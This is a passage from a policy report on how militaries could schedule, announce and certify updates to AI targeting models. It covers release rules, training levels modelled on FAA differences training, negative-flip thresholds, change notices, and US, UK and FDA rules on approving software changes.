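The interface for sensor models, which a targeting model needs most, is also unfinished. AFLCMC still marks it "TBD" in the April 2026 version of the architecture and suggests using an existing aircraft standard. Until engineers settle the interface, a supplier would have to adapt its model separately to each type of trainer.

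Adoption may take longer than writing the standards. The office in charge of each aircraft decides when to put the standards into its simulators, although SCARS provides some of the money. A chart of the central security work, which runs to fiscal 2028, lists only the KC-135, C-5, F-22 and F-16. AFLCMC acknowledges in its April slides that setting standards "isn't enough" and has set up an office to help simulator programmes apply them.

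Rodney Stevens, who heads the Air Force's training purchases, said in November 2025 that the flight programs in its aircraft and its simulators "are not the same". According to AFCEA, the service aims to address the difference over three to five years. A model updated every two weeks would go through 78 releases in three years. A school with desktop trainers for drone video could install the fielded model much sooner, since it needs neither a cockpit nor a virtualised flight program.

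In *I/ITSEC 2026 Preview*, written ahead of the main American conference on military simulation, Fawkes (2026) reports that Stevens described a government reference architecture meant to keep simulators aligned with updates to aircraft software. The April slides describe it as a toolkit that combines SCARS equipment, the Joint Simulation Environment's software and open standards for aircraft systems.

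Fawkes also quotes Capt. Robert Betts, who commands the Navy's training systems centre, on a carrier group that was deploying with an uncrewed vessel. Its sailors had to learn how to interpret the vessel's information and when to trust it. "We've never done it before," Betts said. No public report from the conference appears to describe a trainer that receives each new version of a targeting model.

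## Scheduling, announcing and certifying model changes

Many schools will be unable to install a new targeting model within a day, and many operators will continue to use a training device only once a quarter. Commanders can still control when a new version reaches a unit and what operators learn before they use it.

### Release rules

Suppose developers retrain a model every two weeks. With grouped releases, they keep that schedule and test every version but send only every sixth one to units, so operators see a change every 12 weeks. If the school trains operators on the upcoming version in the week before each release, they start work with the model they have just practised on.

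Grouping versions into one release also leaves out any change that a later version in the same group reverses. However, it delays fixes: one finished at a random time waits an average of one week if releases are fortnightly and six weeks if they come every 12 weeks. A 12-weekly release also combines six fortnightly batches of new data, so developers should keep the intermediate versions in case they need to find out which batch caused a problem.

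A stricter rule is for the unit to train on one version of the model and keep it for the whole deployment. Over six months it would miss about 13 fortnightly versions, which may be tolerable on a quiet border but would be reckless where the enemy changes its decoys every month. Handovers are also awkward, because a departing crew that has learned when to trust version 7 will pass on advice that may be wrong for replacements who arrive with version 20. At a busy front, the freeze might cover only a single operation. At the very least, nobody should replace the model in the middle of a shift.

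Any such schedule needs an urgent route for a failure that cannot wait. It could work like this:

1. A unit reports the failure with recorded examples, such as a launcher decoy with a heater inside that the model labels as real.
2. Developers retrain the model on the new examples and change nothing else.
3. Software replays a fixed set of test scenes and lists the results that changed.
4. One named officer decides whether to release the version.
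5. Each operator gets a short briefing with example pictures. The workstation keeps running the old version until the operator on duty has had it.
6. The urgent approval expires after, say, 30 days. By then the version must pass the normal tests or the unit withdraws it.

The expiry date keeps the urgent route from becoming the normal one. If a third of all releases use the urgent route, the ordinary schedule is probably too slow and the force should shorten it.

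Finally, a unit needs the right to return to the previous version without asking the developers. A shift commander who sees the new version missing guns at two in the morning cannot wait for the supplier's office to open. The workstation should therefore hold the complete earlier bundle, including the label list and display threshold. Going back needs a notice like any other release, because it brings back the old version's mistakes, which operators who joined after the update may never have seen.

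Suppliers can defeat this right if they host the model themselves and retire old versions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help a unit keep its old version. It guarantees that someone in government hears about a change, but not that Sergeant Holm does.

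### When to release at once

The argument against delaying a model update is that the enemy's new decoy already defeats the old model. The Department of War favored speed in its January 2026 memorandum, which tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than AI that does not behave quite as intended. The department wants feedback from operators within days, and its waiver board exists to remove rules that slow fielding.

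An unannounced model change can already mislead an operator. In the assembly-line game, players did worse after an incompatible update even though their assistant had become more accurate.

Suppose, in rough numbers, that Holm's unit meets six heated decoys a day. The old version boxes all six as launchers, and the operators report three of them as real, or two if they are warned about the heaters. The new version ignores the decoys but misses four towed guns a day that the old version found. Operators find one of the four by eye if they don't know about these misses, and three if they do.

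| Choice | Decoys reported as real | Guns missed | Mistakes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, no warning | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Old version, warning about the decoy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| New version, no briefing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| New version, with briefing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With these invented figures, releasing the new version without a briefing gains nothing, and it does harm if a missed gun is worse than a wasted munition. Holding the version for three weeks until the next scheduled release leads to 21 more mistakes than a briefed release would, even with a warning about the decoy. The unit's best option is to send the warning immediately, since a message can be delivered faster than a model, and to install the new version as soon as the briefing is ready.

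The case for installing the new version quickly is much stronger if the enemy puts out 30 decoys a day. At the same rates, even warned operators would report ten of them, compared with three guns missed using the new version without a briefing. The unit should then install the new version at once and brief people afterwards. Quick installation also tends to be better where operators have only seconds, as in defence against incoming drones. They can barely check either version's boxes, so old checking habits matter less and the more accurate version is usually better.

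Waiting is right for most other releases. If a version raises average accuracy by a point or two and doesn't respond to a new threat, a six-week delay does little harm. Waiting is also right when a version draws new false boxes on civilian vehicles in the test scenes, because a later correction can't undo a strike on one.

### How civil aviation grades differences training

An airline pilot who moves between two variants of the same aircraft takes differences training. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades this training from A to E. A board of FAA specialists compares the variants, flies or simulates the new one, and sets the level, using the method in Advisory Circular 120-53B. The board grades training, checking and currency (how recently a pilot must have practised) separately, so a change that takes an hour to learn may still require a demanding test.

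The right-hand column of the table adapts the grades to model updates. Nobody appears to use such a scale for targeting models yet.

| Level | Civil aviation | Possible version for a model update |
|---|---|---|
| A | Self-study, such as a bulletin or new manual pages | Read the change notice |
| B | Aided instruction, such as a lecture, video or computer course | A briefing with example cases and a short quiz |
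| C | Practice with the changed systems on a training device | Mark replayed clips with the new version and see the answer after each |
| D | Practice of manoeuvres on a more capable training device | Complete missions under time pressure, with a pass mark |
| E | A full-flight simulator or the aircraft | A full course and a new qualification, on a simulator or the operational equipment |

If a difference needs level E, the new variant generally counts as another type of aircraft, and the pilot needs a separate rating for it on the licence.

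The upper levels use two broad classes of equipment, flight training devices and full-flight simulators. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026) explains that flight training devices, about 27 per cent of the simulators the FAA qualifies, are used mainly to introduce procedures, and most need no motion system or outside view. The rest are full-flight simulators, which copy a particular type of aircraft. The FAA re-evaluates each simulator every 12 months, or up to every 36 months if its record is consistently good. Two of the ten simulator operators and makers that GAO selected to interview mentioned possible safety problems with the longer intervals. The FAA has reason to lengthen the intervals, though, because it has 25 staff to oversee 1,181 simulators. If a targeting trainer were updated every fortnight, an inspector who visited once a year would see only one version in 26, and would do better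 to check the school's process for installing updates than any single version.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the required training level is too low. The FAA accepted level B for pilots moving from the previous 737, which meant a computer course and no simulator. The course left out MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, and before the aircraft returned to service the FAA required simulator training that covered MCAS. Faulty design was the root cause of both crashes, and a better course would not have fixed it. But Boeing had a commercial interest in a low level, since airlines dislike paying for simulator time. The supplier of a targeting model would have a similar interest, and so might a commander who is short of staff. Measured thresholds make it harder for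 either to argue for a lower level.

### Setting a level from three measurements

Three measures cover most of what an operator needs to relearn. The first is negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. These are counted separately for each dangerous class (one where a mistake can kill civilians or friendly troops), because the overall rate could hide many flips in one of them. The second is the change in how often labels at a given confidence score are right. The third is any change in the labels themselves.

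All the thresholds below are illustrative. A real force would have to set its own from experiments with operators.

| Level | Negative flips in the worst dangerous class | Shift in the share of labels that are right | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 1% | Under 3 points | No change |
| B | 1% to under 3% | 3 to under 8 points | New name or new label, same action |
| C | 3% to under 10% | 8 to under 15 points | One label that calls for a new action |
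| D | 10% to under 25% | 15 to under 30 points | Several such labels |
| E | 25% or more | 30 points or more | A new set of labels |

The highest of the three results sets the level. Suppose version 8 is about to replace version 7, and the testers run both on the same labelled scenes.

| What the testers measured | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Towed guns that version 7 found and version 8 misses | 15 of 300 (5%) | C |
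| Rocket launchers that version 7 found and version 8 misses | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | A |
| Civilian vehicles that version 8 newly marks as military | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | B |
| Labels scored from 0.75 to 0.85 that are right | 80% before, 74% now | B |
| New label, "destroyed vehicle" | Operators must not report it as a target | C |

The update is level C, so Holm has to practise on replayed clips before she uses version 8. Version 8 finds 24 guns that version 7 missed but misses 15 that version 7 found, so its total rises from 210 to 219 of the 300. Judged by accuracy alone, the update would have seemed to require no practice.

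A small test set can leave the level of a change uncertain. With 15 flips among 300 guns, or 5 per cent, the true rate is probably between 3 and 8 per cent, which is still level C. Three flips among 60 guns give the same 5 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 2 to 14 per cent, which spans levels B to D. A school with few pictures of a dangerous class should choose the higher level.

Each release should be compared with the version the operator last practised with, because four releases that each lose 0.9 per cent of towed guns all pass as level A but could together reach level C. Two people on the same shift may therefore need different training for the same release, for example if one was on leave for the previous five. If the training records show which version each operator last practised with, software can work out what training each of them needs.

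The same records could trigger requalification, in which the operator has to pass the full test again. Sensible triggers would be:

- a difference of level E between the practised and fielded versions
- a failed check after training at a lower level
- a switch to a new kind of sensor
- a fixed time since the last practice, perhaps six months, however little the model has changed.

The burden on operators need not be large. If 26 releases a year comprised 20 at level A taking ten minutes each, five at level B taking half an hour each, and one at level C taking three hours, an operator would spend just under nine hours a year on them.

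### What belongs in a change notice

"Version 8 is 93 per cent accurate, up from 90" gives Holm no reason to look along a hedge. A useful notice starts with what she has to do differently and shows her the cases. For the update above it might read:

> Version 8 replaces version 7 at 06:00 on Monday. This is a Level C change, which requires 40 minutes of replayed clips before your first shift. Hedges need to be searched by eye because version 8 misses some towed guns that version 7 found, mostly with the barrel pointing away from the camera (pictures 1 to 4). "Destroyed vehicle" is a new label, and boxes with this label should not be reported as targets (pictures 5 and 6). Labels scored around 0.80 are now right about three times in four, down from four in five. Version 8 ignores the launcher decoys with heaters (pictures 7 and 8). The shift commander can restore version 7.

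Each picture should appear twice, once with the old version's boxes and once with the new version's. Solomon and colleagues found that people were much better at spotting a bad update when they watched two versions of an agent where the versions' results differed most. Paired pictures apply the same idea on paper.

Somebody other than the developers should choose the cases, because developers will be tempted to show the repaired decoy and leave out the lost guns. Drawing at random from the flips in each dangerous class gives a fairer sample than hand-picking and keeps out freak cases that an operator will never meet again.

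A good notice is also useful to an enemy, who would learn from this one to park guns beside hedges with their barrels turned away. The force should therefore keep it on the workstation, where the unit can delete it, and out of the group chats through which Ukrainian drone schools pass on much of their news. The force also has to avoid sending too many notices, because operators will stop reading them if every fortnightly release comes with a page of text. Putting the level in the first line lets operators see at a glance whether a release affects their work.

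A retrained model's new mistakes are sometimes too scattered to describe in a sentence. Whoever writes the notice should then say so and tell operators to check more boxes for the first week, although this is weaker advice than describing a specific pattern to watch for.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on weapons that can select their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Software that points out possible targets to a weapon's operator counts as semi-autonomous.

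Both groups have to be retested after changes. After a weapon's initial operational tests, later changes need "appropriate" testing, as directed by the Pentagon test office DOT&E, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new "operating states" and examine each one. This language suits conventional software well, but a retrained model can keep exactly the same states, modes and menus and make different mistakes in them. The rule would cover lost guns only if a tester treated them as degraded safety or as one of the "other relevant changes" the directive mentions.

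Autonomous weapons, with some defensive exceptions, also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

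The directive allows fast retraining. Before officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, they must confirm that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive requires the services to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, and to review the training "periodically" so that operators understand the system's limitations. These requirements set no review interval and do not mention software versions, so an operator certified on version 1 can remain certified on version 7 without anyone breaking the directive.

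The rules might not cover Holm's equipment at all, since they exempt unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A model that marks tanks in video from an unarmed reconnaissance drone could be exempt even though another drone attacks the tanks it marks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition.

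### Whether the rules changed in 2026

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, required an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also required intelligence and defence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including in service, within 120 days. A requirement to count negative flips would fit naturally in those methods.

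According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the directive's review process into law, add testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. DOT&E would oversee the testing, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds.

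The committee largely followed a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Under that bill, a verification would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant" of the verified system. One verification could therefore cover 78 fortnightly versions. If officials compare each new version only with its predecessor, rather than with the version that passed, a long series of small changes could add up to a large one without being caught. The bill separately requires suitable testing of later changes, again as DOT&E directs.

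Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest to setting a timetable for operators, as it would require a quarterly review of training material and doctrine. A model retrained fortnightly would still go through six or seven versions between reviews. The bill also calls for records of target selection detailed enough for a later investigation, but these would be of limited use without the model's version number.

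The House committee's draft would bring Holm's equipment under the directive. It would extend the directive to AI that supports target development or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, called this a "big change". Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, favoured oversight but worried that restrictions might not be loosened soon enough as the software improves.

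None of these texts ties an operator's qualification to a model version, and no public rule elsewhere appears to do so. The services may soon have a convenient place to add such a rule. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memorandum of 30 November set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. The qualifications for those jobs could include, from the start, the model version an operator has practised with.

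### British rules

The British Ministry of Defence published its directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. The directive puts into practice five principles from the ministry's 2022 policy and makes a senior officer in each major defence organisation responsible for applying them. Two of the principles are that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs, and that the system must be reliable.

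The principle of understanding seems a better basis for change notices than anything in Directive 3000.09. If Holm were British and had learned only version 1, her superiors would struggle to argue that she appropriately understood the outputs of version 7. But the principle leaves the details to each organisation. It sets no number of negative flips after which an operator no longer counts as understanding the model, and an organisation could decide that a yearly course on AI in general is enough.

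### Approving changes in advance

American medical device regulators have faced the same problem of software that keeps changing after approval. Companies used to have to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration for many significant changes to a device. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and two years later the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software.

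In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the software for each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, provided that the new version still detects at least 90 per cent of strokes in a test set kept apart from the training data. Only a version that passes could go to hospitals, and it would not need a new application. Extending the software to children would need a new application unless the plan had covered it.

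In its guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to explain in the plan how they will tell users about each update. It can require labelling that keeps up with the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

Much of this could carry over to targeting models. Directive 3000.09 already lets an autonomous weapon change within the scope of its approval, and a plan could define that scope in numbers. It might allow retraining on new pictures of existing classes under new camouflage, with no more than 3 per cent negative flips in any dangerous class, and exclude new kinds of target. The officials would sign once, and each fortnightly release would only need to be checked against the plan. The plan could also set how much training operators need for each kind of change. This would go further than the medical rules, under which a doctor can receive an updated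 label and never read it.

The biggest obstacle to adapting the medical approach to weapons is that an enemy deliberately changes what the model sees. A medical test set stays useful for years because tumours and strokes keep the same appearance, but a test set of last spring's decoys may be a poor guide to how a model will handle this autumn's. A plan for a weapon would therefore need a rule for renewing the test scenes as well as the model. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a list of a targeting model's weaknesses can't be published. Patients, doctors and rival companies can read a medical label and complain about it, but far fewer people would see the list and notice a mistake in it.

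If an update goes wrong, a hospital can also usually switch off the software and let radiologists read the scans as before, while a crew under drone attack may have nothing else to rely on. The FDA is independent of the companies whose plans it approves, whereas a defence ministry would be approving changes to its own weapons under pressure from commanders to hurry. The ministry could at least give the decision to a test office that does not answer to the programme, and pay for enough testers to review a new version every fortnight.
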